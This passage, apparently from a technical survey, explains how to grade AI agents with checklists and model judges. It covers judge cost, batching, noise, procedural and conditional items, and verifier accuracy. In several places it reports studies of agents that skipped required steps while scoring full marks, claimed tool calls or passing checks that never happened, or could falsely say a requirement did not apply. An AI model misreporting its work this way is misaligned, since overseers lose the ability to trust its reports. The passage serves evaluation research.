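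Asgari and colleagues also gave 36 labelled reports from four of the environments to Opus and had it revise its generated list once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 83%, and the new list caught every flawed report. Opus had dropped the required recommendations and added an item checking whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That item caught all 12 unforeseen omissions, and none of the items that came from the labels failed a correct report.

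This item is very coarse, and it worked partly because the judge could compare the report with a complete inventory. When Opus reviewed the list without labels, it deleted the item as vague, and the share of unforeseen omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one attempt and 8% in another. Sonnet replaced the open question with a list of the weaknesses it expected, and the share fell to 25%. Splitting a broad item into named parts can therefore miss omissions that nobody anticipated.

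Asgari and colleagues got the best protection by combining two rules. One froze items that came from people or labels. The other used the attribution to block revisions that deleted items with unique catches or added items with any blame. With both rules, 9 of 10 series of revisions stayed within 5 points of their starting quality on held-out environments.

### Loosening the rule

An evaluator can also reduce false fails by letting a run miss one item. For the generated list, this raised the share of correct runs that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, whereas three rounds of rewording had no effect. But it also lets real omissions pass. In the payroll environment, the hand-written list caught five flawed reports, four of them by only one item. Those four would pass under this rule, including the report that left out the logging problem. Panavas and colleagues found that when an office agent missed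 only one item, it was often a control such as an approval.

In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a run fails only if it fails an item marked "crux" or "critical". The other items count only towards a separate partial-credit score. A refund checklist could mark the agreement as critical and still record whether the email had a subject line.

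## What fine checklists do to judging cost and error

Each item added to a checklist costs money to judge and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The cost depends mainly on whether the judge receives the items one at a time or together.

### How many tokens the judge reads

Model providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, for what a model reads and for what it writes. Suppose a trajectory has $L$ tokens and a checklist has $n$ items of $c$ tokens each. If every item gets its own call, the judge rereads the trajectory each time:

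$$\text{tokens read} = n(L + c)$$

The alternative is batching, which means asking about several items in one call. If a single call covers the whole checklist, then

$$\text{tokens read} = L + nc$$

The table applies this to the six-item and 24-item refund checklists, for a trajectory of 100,000 tokens and items of 50 tokens.

| How the judge reads | 6 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 600,300 | 2,401,200 |
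| Separate calls with a cached trajectory | 150,300 | 331,200 |
| One batched call | 100,300 | 101,200 |

Adding the 18 trivial items quadruples the reading with separate calls, but adds less than 1% to a batched call.

The middle row assumes prompt caching, in which a provider stores the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. If cached tokens cost a fraction $k$ of the full price ($k = 0.1$ in the table), $n$ separate calls cost the same as $L(1 + (n-1)k) + nc$ full-price tokens.

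This saving requires putting the trajectory before the item in the prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put the item first, so they paid full price for the text being graded in almost every call to one of their judges, GPT-5.6 Luna. The cache reduced the cost of only the fixed instructions at the top.

These formulas leave out the judge's output. The judge has to reason about each item and explain its verdict whether items are batched or judged separately, so batching saves much less on output than on input.

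They also don't fit a judge that is itself an agent, because it opens files and runs code instead of receiving the whole record. Each session has a starting cost, and each item adds some inspection. If three items concern the same spreadsheet, one session can open it once, but three sessions would each have to find and open it.

### Measured costs

Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive models make 5,003 judgements on student answers, chatbot replies, essays and dialogues. Judging whole checklists took 1,021 requests, and judging items separately took 4.9 times as many. The cost rose far less: 1.82 times for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. (DeepSeek's figure partly reflects which companies happened to serve its requests. At list prices it would be 1.56.)

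The main reason is that output made up more than half of each judge's bill. Caching had a smaller effect, since GPT-5.6 Luna's ratio would have been only 2.36 without it. But these texts were short, often shorter than the judge's fixed instructions. The ratio should be much higher for an agent's trajectory, where reading accounts for most of the cost.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, found it expensive to judge each item separately on investment banking tasks, in which an agent builds spreadsheets and presentations. Experts wrote 67 to 128 items per task, with a median of 104. When GPT-5.4 judged the items one at a time using the *Autorubric* framework, each call resent about 357,000 tokens, which adds up to between 24 and 46 million tokens per task. The first task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the run.

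With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, the same framework cost $80.92 for all 24 tasks. The agents' work on those tasks cost $14.36, so checking the work cost 5.6 times as much as doing it.

Their own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that inspects the finished files and can grade many items in one session. They varied the number of items per session and compared Gandalf's verdicts with those of practising bankers. The score is F1 on unmet items, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the judge finds more of the unmet items and raises fewer false alarms.

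| Items per session | F1 on unmet items | Cost for 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Each time the sessions halved in size, the cost rose by 57% to 68%. It would have doubled if the sessions had shared no work. Accuracy improved slightly as sessions shrank to 16 items, then declined slightly. The decline could easily be chance, since a nearly identical setup with 16 items per session scored 0.877 in another of their experiments.

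Changing the model was a better use of money than shrinking the sessions. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.883 for $14.00 when grading about half a checklist per session, while Gemini 3 Flash cost $25.72 for about the same score.

An agentic judge can cost more than separate calls. On a set of personal assistant tasks with about 16 items each, the agentic judge Gandalf cost $7.68 and had an F1 score of 0.955, while separate calls through *Autorubric* cost $1.43 and had an F1 score of 0.934. Separate calls reread the trajectory each time, which is affordable when the checklist is short.

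### What batching does to the verdicts

A batched judge makes many decisions about the same text, and those decisions may affect one another. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a halo effect in which judges give similar scores to criteria they see together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one item shifts with the other items in the call, even though the answer being graded stays the same.

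The largest measured loss of accuracy is in *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,486 judgements on whether a model's answer met one requirement of an instruction. The paper compares judging each requirement in a separate call with judging the whole checklist in one call, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones.

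| Judge | Separate, with reasoning | Batched, with reasoning | Separate, no reasoning | Batched, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.4% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.2% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 63.4% |

Batching lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points in every comparison. Skipping the reasoning lowered it by nearly as much, so an evaluator who batches to save money should at least keep the reasoning.

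The gap is probably smaller on ordinary items, because Pan and colleagues built their benchmark from items that batched judges find hard. They had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the items on which the models disagreed. They then took the correct labels from models that looked at those items again, in a stage designed to reduce interference between items.

Batching also made scores depend more on the choice of judge. When three judges graded the same answers against whole checklists without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

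Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, looked at the direction of the errors. They tested two judges on medical and scientific answers from two models, for eight settings in all, and took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct label. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also made the judges change their verdicts more often when asked again in seven of the eight.

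The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, marked more items as "met", including both items that were met and items that were not. This increase was much larger for items early and in the middle of the list than for those near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

The same experiments show how leniency hides differences between answers. The judges scored answers in groups of eight, with each group answering the same question. In one setting with the smaller judge, batching raised the share of groups with eight identical scores from 2.6% to 33.8%.

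Other studies found weaker effects. Rao and Callison-Burch found no consistent effect across 27 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 13, fell in 11 and stayed the same in three. Only four changes were larger than chance would explain, two in each direction, and none of those four involved met-or-unmet items. In Dücker and colleagues' study, F1 differed by only 0.022 between the best and worst session sizes.

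These results are compatible if batching mainly hurts weak judges and judges that must make many decisions about a long text. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects for research reports but a much larger loss for coding agents. They recommend small batches, or single items, where the budget allows. Rao and Callison-Burch's study used short texts with about five items each. Gandalf's sessions were long, but it could go back to a file for each item instead of relying on one reading.

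### Leniency and the one unmet item

A lenient judge makes fewer mistakes on items that the agent met and more on items that it didn't. In a run with a single omission, the agent has met almost every item, so a more lenient judge can be more accurate overall but worse at finding the omission.

Suppose that a judge correctly judges 95% of met items and 80% of unmet ones when each item gets a separate call, and that batching the items changes these rates to 99% and 50%. On the 24-item refund checklist, with 23 items met and the agreement unmet, batching raises the judge's expected accuracy from 94% to 97% but lowers its chance of catching the missing agreement from 80% to 50%.

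The banking data show the same problem on a larger scale. The agents met 66.3% of the items, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate. Another judge in the comparison, Agent-as-a-Judge, assessed 82% of all items correctly but missed 36% of the unmet ones.

This is why Dücker and colleagues report F1 on unmet items. It combines precision, the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unmet items that the judge finds:

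$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A judge that always answers "met" has a recall of zero and so scores zero. Correct verdicts on met items don't enter the formula, so trivial items that the judge correctly marks as met can't raise the score.

F1 depends on how many items are unmet. A judge that always answers "unmet" would score 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on the assistant tasks, where agents failed more items, so F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable.

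Like balanced accuracy, it gives missed omissions and false alarms equal weight. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864, missing about 115 of the 831 unmet items and raising about 111 false alarms. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it scored slightly lower, 0.849, but missed only about 22 and raised about 266 false alarms. An evaluator looking for skipped work might well prefer GPT-6.1-Sol.

### When one omission disappears in the noise

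Judging errors also make the pass ratio vary. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. One verdict then has a variance of $e(1-e)$, and the average of $n$ verdicts has a standard deviation of

$$\text{noise} = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

Skipping one item changes the true pass ratio by $1/n$. (The measured change is a little smaller, $(1-2e)/n$ on average, because the judge can also be wrong about the skipped item.) Dividing the change by the noise gives

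$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,e(1-e)}}$$

A longer checklist reduces both, but the signal shrinks faster. The table uses $e = 0.05$. Its last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on any two items.

| Items | Signal (points) | Noise (points) | Signal/noise | Signal/noise, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
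| 104 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Gandalf's verdicts differed from the bankers' on 9.2% of the items, or about ten items on a typical banking checklist. One skipped requirement would be hard to see in a total with ten errors. At this error rate, the noise exceeds the signal once a checklist has more than 21 items.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to get any item wrong, which is too pessimistic for trivial items. A judge will rarely be wrong about whether a refund is greater than zero. If the 18 trivial items each had an error rate of 0.5%, the ratio for the 24-item checklist would be 1.6, not far below the 1.9 for six items. Items that the judge never gets wrong add no noise, and they dilute the signal and the existing noise equally.

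#### Correlated errors

If the errors on any two items have a correlation of $r$, the noise becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}$$

Adding items no longer averages the errors away. The noise stays above $\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$ (about 7 points for $r = 0.1$) however long the checklist gets, while the signal keeps shrinking.

Some correlation is likely, because a judge that misreads one passage may misjudge every item that depends on it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a halo effect in essay scoring. After a statistical adjustment, the correlation between a judge's scores for different traits of the same essay averaged 0.264 across judges, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. These figures depend heavily on the adjustment method, and under a common method no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of two human raters. The figures also come from essay grading,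 so they don't give a value of $r$ for agent checklists.

Errors that recur in every run matter less when an evaluator compares two agents. If the judge always fails the item on the log entry, both agents lose the same point and the difference between their scores doesn't change.

#### Reading the verdicts one by one

The noise comes from adding up verdicts, so it doesn't affect an evaluator who reads them individually. In this model, the judge is right about the agreement 95% of the time, whether the checklist has six items or 104.

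The advantage is clearest over many runs. Suppose an agent skips the agreement in exactly 10 of 100 runs, and the judge makes independent errors at a rate of 5%. The average pass ratio on the 24-item checklist falls by about 0.4 percentage points, with noise of about the same size. The share of runs that pass the agreement item falls by about 10 points, with noise of about 2 points. For a checklist of $n$ items, looking at the item itself improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 4.9 here.

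Averaging over more runs can't remove a lenient bias, however.

With a longer checklist, anyone reading individual verdicts also has more errors to check against the trajectory. At a 5% error rate per item, a flawless run gets an average of 1.2 wrong "unmet" verdicts with 24 items, compared with 0.3 with six. Items the task never called for can add more false fails.

### Judging the same item several times

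An evaluator can also reduce noise by asking the judge about the same item $K$ times and averaging the answers or taking a majority vote. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, use this to train models on checklist scores. They separate the variation in verdicts into stable differences between answers and noise from the judge changing its mind. Averaging $K$ verdicts leaves the stable part alone and divides the noise by $K$. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the stable share of the variation is

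$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. For $\phi = 0.5$, the share is 0.50 with one verdict, 0.75 with three, 0.83 with five and 0.88 with seven. The cost rises in proportion to $K$, but each further verdict adds less to the share.

In their experiments, the benefit levelled off at five verdicts. Going from five to seven took 40% more calls and changed the trained models' results by at most 0.54%, with three of the four results getting worse. The experiments measured how well models trained on the verdicts performed, not how often the judge caught an omission, so five isn't necessarily the right number for grading agents.

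Repeating a call only corrects errors that vary from one call to the next. If a judge wrongly credits an item 5% of the time and each call is independent, a majority of three calls is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if it misreads the item and wrongly credits it 70% of the time, a majority of five calls is wrong 84% of the time, so voting makes its verdicts more consistent but raises the error rate.

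Yin and colleagues found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. When their judge always chose the most probable next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges tend to be wrong about the same items, so a second judge may miss many of the first one's errors. They compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on HealthBench's met-or-unmet items and checked how three language models judged the same items. The models repeated Jev's mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 if their errors had been independent. Combining the judges' verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

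Repeated judging with separate calls also uses many tokens, because it multiplies $n(L+c)$ by $K$. For the 100,000-token trajectory and 24 items, five votes per item would take 12 million input tokens. Five batched passes would take about 506,000, roughly a fifth of the tokens needed for one round of separate calls. However, batching makes judgments more lenient, and all five passes could share that error.

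*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) suggests using several judges only for items on which the first judge has low confidence. That would save calls on trivial items, where the answer is rarely in doubt. It would not help when the first judge confidently marks a skipped requirement as met.

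## Atomic items for procedures

Asking the judge more often can't fix an item that checks for the wrong thing. Items about procedures are especially easy to get wrong because they can name the right step but omit when the agent had to take it or what evidence would show that it did.

### What a correct result can hide

The airline agent earned full marks without re-checking its cancellations, and other agents have also earned full marks while breaking procedural rules. Sharma and colleagues examined many more runs with AgentPex, their tool for checking runs against rules that a language model extracts from the agent's instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, earned full marks on 58 of the customer-service runs, and 48 of those 58 broke at least one procedural rule.

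Many of the violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which made up 449 of the 723 violations counted for this model. Others mattered more, including 30 cases where the model didn't re-check the database after changing it and 11 where it did arithmetic without the required calculator. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts in seven cases without authenticating them. The 83% includes every successful run that broke at least one rule, so the share that skipped something important must be lower.

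In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) asked the same question about three newer models on airline and retail tasks. A judge checked whether each agent followed the policy, described it truthfully, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, counting only successful runs that passed every check cut Mistral-Large-3's success rate from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order.

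The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% of the rejections. They did not look for violations that the judge had missed. Many of the violations were false statements, such as a misquoted refund policy, so these figures don't measure skipped steps alone.

Even a judge that sees every step can miss a violation if it is told to assess something else. When Mohammadi told such a judge to assess only the final reply, it flagged all 50 refunds that the agent paid without checking eligibility, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

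*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) scores coding agents separately on the end result and on whether they followed instructions, including any prescribed order. The two scores correlated at 0.89 across 15 agents. Agents that produce better results also tend to follow instructions better, but an evaluator can't infer from this whether a particular run skipped a step.

### The parts of a procedural item

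An item about a prescribed step may need up to four parts. For the refund's requirement (c), they are:

| Part | What it settles | Requirement (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the requirement applies | The agent pays a refund |
| Action | What has to happen | The customer agrees to the amount |
| Order | What it must come before or after | Before the payment |
| Evidence | What in the record would show it | A customer message accepting the stated amount |

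The full item is "If the agent paid a refund, the customer accepted that amount in a message before the payment." Some requirements need fewer parts. For example, the shop wants the agent to log the reason for each refund, but may not care whether it does so before or after sending the email.

The four parts together describe one requirement, and an evaluator who checks them as separate items can miss a violation. Suppose one item is whether the customer agreed to the amount and another is whether the agent paid. An agent pays $40, then writes, "I've refunded $40. Is that all right?", and the customer says yes. Both items pass, although the agent broke the rule by paying before the customer agreed.

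A third item, "the agreement came before the payment", would catch this run but still give it two points out of three. If the customer never agreed, the judge would also have to decide the order of an event that didn't happen. Agreement before payment therefore has to stay a single item. The payment can still have a separate item for requirement (d), which says where the money must go.

### Agreement before payment as a logical rule

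Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a version of it to write rules that a program can check against an agent's tool calls, without a judge. Three of its operators are enough for most of the refund procedure:

- $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at some step, now or later.
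- $p \,\mathsf{W}\, q$, read "$p$ weak until $q$", means that $p$ holds at every step before the first $q$, and at every step if $q$ never happens.

Requirement (c) then becomes

$$\neg\,\text{pay} \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{agree}$$

In words, the agent makes no payment until the customer agrees, and if the customer never agrees, it makes no payment at all.

AgentLTL also has a ready-made predicate, Before(agree, pay), which is true if the first agreement comes before the first payment. It is false if either event is missing. The two versions differ when the agent rightly refuses a refund:

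| Run | "The customer agreed" | "The agent paid" | Before(agree, pay) | ¬pay W agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, then payment | met | met | true | true |
| Payment, then agreement | met | met | false | false |
| Payment, no agreement | unmet | met | false | false |
| Refund refused, no payment | unmet | unmet | false | true |

The weak-until rule gives the right answer in all four cases, while the Before rule fails the agent that correctly refused. The weak-until rule doesn't check that an eligible customer got a refund, so the checklist still needs the item on payment.

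Neither version checks the amount. An agent could get agreement to $40 and pay $60, or pay $40 and later pay another $25 without asking. To cover these cases, the rule has to apply to every payment $x$:

$$\forall x \in \text{payments}:\;\; \neg\,\text{pay}(x) \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{agree}(x)$$

Here agree($x$) is true at the step where the customer accepts the amount of payment $x$.

In the weak-until rule, the predicates "pay" and "agree" must each be true only at the step where the event occurs. AgentLTL's standard predicate for a tool call, Called, ignores order, so a rule built from it would accept a payment that came before the agreement. The rule therefore needs custom predicates that check a particular step, which the language lets users write.

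AgentLTL's traces also contain only tool calls, but the customer's agreement is a message. The evaluator therefore has to add the conversation to the trace, and someone or something has to decide whether "fine, go ahead" accepts the $40. A judge could find the message that expresses agreement and let the program check the order of events. The judge would then answer one question instead of two, but a wrong answer would still make the rule's result wrong.

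A program can enforce some rules during the run. For example, it can block an attempt to pay without agreement, because nothing the agent does later can repair that violation. But it can't tell that the agent has broken a rule such as $\mathsf{F}\,\text{log}$, which requires the agent to eventually log the reason, until the run ends. In tests by Elkoussy and Perez, blocking forbidden calls with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models.

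#### How often agents get the order wrong

The same seven models followed written procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls, using tools that did simple arithmetic. Without enforcement, every model did worst at following the order. The models passed 11% to 69% of the checks on the full sequence, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on how many times they called each tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs and passed 95% of the count checks, but only 15% of the sequence checks. Checking only whether each step happened would have missed most of that model's violations.

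The sequence check is a very coarse item, since one misplaced call out of 50 fails it. Every model passed checks on pairs of calls more often, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still passed only 31% of them. Elkoussy and Perez think many of the failures came from models sending calls in parallel when the procedure prescribed them one at a time. This breaks the rule without doing harm when the tools do arithmetic, but the order matters when the two calls are a check and a payment.

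### Steps that apply only under a condition

Many procedures contain steps that depend on the case, such as sending a refund request to a manager if the purchase is too old. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) was early to treat this structure separately. Its benchmark, ComplexBench, tests single text answers to 1,150 instructions. It distinguishes requirements that all apply together from chains, where tasks follow one another, and selections, where a condition decides which requirements apply. These structures can contain one another.

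In one selection task, the model must describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. With one checklist item for each language, even a perfect answer would fail one item. Wen and colleagues wrote a yes/no question for each requirement and each structure, and combined the answers according to which questions depended on which, instead of simply averaging them. They also rewrote the conditions so that each branch was correct equally often. Otherwise, a model that tended to choose the first branch could have appeared to apply the condition correctly.

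With agents, the evaluator often can't tell in advance which branch will apply. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) mark items that depend on the branch as conditional when they write the rubric, then decide after the run whether the condition held. In one task, the agent has to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or report that no such flight exists. Direct flights did exist, so the seat price item counted. The agent earned 1 of its 4 points and all 9 points on the other two items, for a total of 10 out of 13. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have dropped the seat price item, and the same work on the other two would have scored 9 out of 9.

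Dropping an item that doesn't apply can give a lower score than marking it as met. Suppose a checklist has six items, two of them don't apply, and the agent skips one of the other four. Its pass ratio is 3/4 (75%) if the evaluator drops the two items and 5/6 (83%) if the evaluator marks them as met. A logical rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a program that counts satisfied rules gives the higher score.

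Losing the trigger has the opposite effect, because the item then fails runs it never applied to. Sharma and colleagues checked ten rules that their tool had extracted from instructions and found that nine were faithful and one had lost its condition.

The judge also has to use the facts of the case, not the agent's account of them, to decide whether the trigger was met. If the agent tells the customer that the purchase is too old, the judge needs the purchase date to check this. Otherwise an agent could avoid a requirement by wrongly stating that it didn't apply.

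Agents do skip conditional steps. Besides the scripted runs with planted faults, Mohammadi ran a real agent on 60 support cases. It failed 13 by stopping too early, all in cases that required escalation. The judge told to check each step, which had caught every planted fault of four types, flagged only 6 of these 13 runs. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order and gave the customer an answer that sounded final. An item such as "if the order was already refunded, the agent escalated the case" would specify which call the judge should look for.

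### When one mistake affects later steps

Steps in a procedure often use the results of earlier steps, so a single mistake can make several items fail. In one task from Rosset and colleagues, the agent had to list the members of two bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for choosing the wrong person but gave full credit for the lookup, because it grades each step by whether it was reasonable given the information the agent had at the time.

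Suppose the agent handling the refund misreads a price of $40 as $60. It gets the customer to agree to $60, pays $60 and confirms $60 by email. If the items on agreement, payment and email all require "the correct amount", one misreading causes three failures. The evaluator can avoid this by checking for the correct amount in one item and using the others to check whether the agreement and the email match what the agent paid.

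This rule can excuse skipped work if the checklist has no item for the skipped step. An agent that never looked up the purchase date had no reason to think the purchase was too old, so its payment might seem reasonable. Checking the date therefore needs its own item.

Grading steps independently can also make a failed task look good. Rosset and colleagues therefore report both a score for how well the agent carried out the steps and a yes/no verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent blocked by a login page can earn full marks for its steps but still fail the task.

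Overlapping rules cause similar trouble. In Sharma and colleagues' tool, the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message could appear in two sets of rules, and both would penalise the same message. Elkoussy and Perez use weights to limit repeated penalties. A check on a call's exact arguments has a weight of 1, compared with 3 or 4 for checks on counts and order, so an early calculation error that spoils later arguments lowers the score less. In a refund, however, the low weight would also reduce the penalty for paying the wrong card.

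Under all-must-pass scoring, repeated penalties don't change the result, but they still make it harder to see what went wrong.

### Requirements the task never stated

Rosset and colleagues call a rubric item that goes beyond the task a phantom criterion. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on a ticket site and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also asked for ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9. Without those three items it scored 5 out of 6, which changed the result from failure to success.

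The researchers now tell the model that writes the rubric to include only what the task needs, and they have it write the rubric before it sees the run. When a single call both wrote the rubric and graded the run, the model tended to write items that fitted what the agent had done. Such a rubric is unlikely to mention a step the agent skipped.

Each item in Qin and colleagues' model-written checklists must include an exact quotation from the task, and a program checks that the quoted words appear there. All 713 items, from 87 tasks, passed this check. The items must also make sense on their own, not repeat one another, and apply to every valid way of doing the task.

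A quotation doesn't guarantee that the item is fair. An evaluator could quote "email the customer a confirmation" and then require the email to say when the money will arrive. The quotations also can't show whether a requirement is missing from the checklist, since the program checks only the items that are there.

#### Results of the computer-use verifier

Rosset and colleagues put their rules about conditions, dependence and invented requirements into a verifier for agents that operate a web browser. They compared its verdicts, and those of two older verifiers, with human labels of whether each task succeeded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier passed.

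| Verifier | Agreement, 140 runs | False positives, 140 runs | Agreement, 106 runs | False positives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| Rosset and colleagues | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

A better model doesn't explain the whole difference. When the older verifiers used the same model as the new one, their agreement was at most 0.43 on the first set and 0.36 on the second. But the new verifier rejected almost a third of the runs that people considered successful.

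The figures for the 106 runs look better than they should, because the annotators had already seen the verifier's verdicts and reasons when they gave the labels used here. Before seeing them, the annotators agreed with the verifier at 0.39 and with one another at 0.57. Some of the later agreement comes from annotators recognizing failures they had overlooked, but some may come from deference to the verifier.

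How much the rubric rules contributed is uncertain. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gain in agreement to good rubric design, but describe this estimate as anecdotal. The verifier also selects the most relevant screenshots for each item, which could account for much of the improvement. The results don't show that finer items are better, either. In a run the paper describes as typical, the rubric had only three items for 47 screenshots.

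### When several routes are valid

A rule that requires steps in a fixed order is easy for a program to check, but it can be far too strict for an agent that chooses its own route, even if it makes no errors on scripted runs. Mohammadi tested a rule that required the support desk's tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 planted faults in which the agent used the wrong tool, and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. On a real agent's runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the main checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have been faulty, because the main checker doesn't enforce every step.

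Suppose the shop requires the checks on identity, date and agreement before payment, and the log entry and email after it, but allows any order within each group. The agent can then complete the six requirements in 3! × 2! = 12 different orders. A fixed sequence would fail eleven of them. Separate rules that each check must come before payment would accept all twelve and still catch a payment made before a check is complete. An item should therefore specify an order only if reversing the steps would matter.

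Cao and colleagues found the same kind of problem in the benchmark they studied, where some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. One part of the scoring could accept such an alternative while the database check penalised it.

A valid alternative still has to respect what the task prescribes. Rosset and colleagues give credit to an agent that finds the right answer elsewhere when a website is blocked, but they count it as an error if the agent silently ignores a website the user named.

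### Requirements that apply to every record

Suppose an agent has to refund each of 50 customers who bought a faulty product, and the checklist has five other items. If one item covers all the refunds, missing one customer lowers the pass ratio by 17 points, the same as missing all 50. If each customer has a separate item, a missed refund lowers the ratio by only 1.8 points, but the other five requirements together make up just 9% of it.

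An evaluator can avoid both problems by checking every customer separately but putting only one item in the checklist. If the agent refunded 49 of 50 customers, the item is unmet, and a note gives the count and names the customer the agent missed. Code should do the checking where possible, because a judge that makes occasional errors is likely to fail some correct run when it checks many refunds. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of completed refunds, independently of each other, only about 61% of the runs that refunded all 50 customers would pass.

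A requirement that applies repeatedly can dominate the violation count. Sharma and colleagues found that 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's violations came from the rule against combining messages and tool calls, which applied to every message the agent sent. Counting the runs that broke this rule, rather than the messages, would stop it from hiding rarer violations such as a skipped check.

In AgentLTL, the rule for the refunds would be

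$$\forall x \in D:\;\; \text{CalledWith}(\text{refund}, \{\text{customer}: x\})$$

where $D$ is the list of customers. The difficulty is where the list comes from. AgentLTL builds it from the record of the run. If the agent opened only the first page of results, with 20 names, and refunded those 20, the rule is satisfied although 30 customers got nothing. If the agent never opened the list, $D$ is empty and the rule is automatically true. The evaluator needs either a list from the shop's own database or another item asking whether the agent retrieved all the names.

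Elkoussy and Perez encountered the empty-list problem with one of their rules, which required every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in a tool result. More answers satisfied the rule when they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence. For the two larger models, most of the additional passing answers were refusals, which passed because they contained no file paths, identifiers or numbers to check.

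### Steps the agent only says it took

An agent can also report a step it never carried out. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 would sometimes get the customer's confirmation, say it was going ahead, and then not make the tool call. Mismatches between words and actions made up 18.9% of the errors in its rejected airline successes. Podivilov and colleagues describe coding agents that reported their checks had passed although the record showed failures.

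A judge that follows the procedure step by step may not notice a false claim. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to otherwise correct runs. The judge told to check each step caught an apology mentioning a voucher all eight times, but the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. One of these said the agent had cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge listed the six correct steps and passed the run. No step in the procedure was missing, so the checklist needs another item: "every action that the agent reports to the customer appears in its tool calls."

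Items should also state what counts as evidence. Qin and colleagues, for example, exclude the agent's own statements. Rosset and colleagues grade each item twice, once from the agent's actions and messages and once with the screenshots, and rely on the screenshots if the two grades conflict.

A tool call is weaker evidence than its result, because the call can fail. In AgentLTL, Called(log) is true even if the logging tool returned an error, while another predicate, CalledWithResult, also checks the result. For requirement (e), the item should require a successful log entry.

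Judges can miss changes in the evidence even when the rules on evidence are clear. In 218 cases where their judge had marked an item as met, Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" in 73.5% of cases, abstained in 4.6%, and still marked the item as met in the remaining 21.9%.

### When the record can't settle an item

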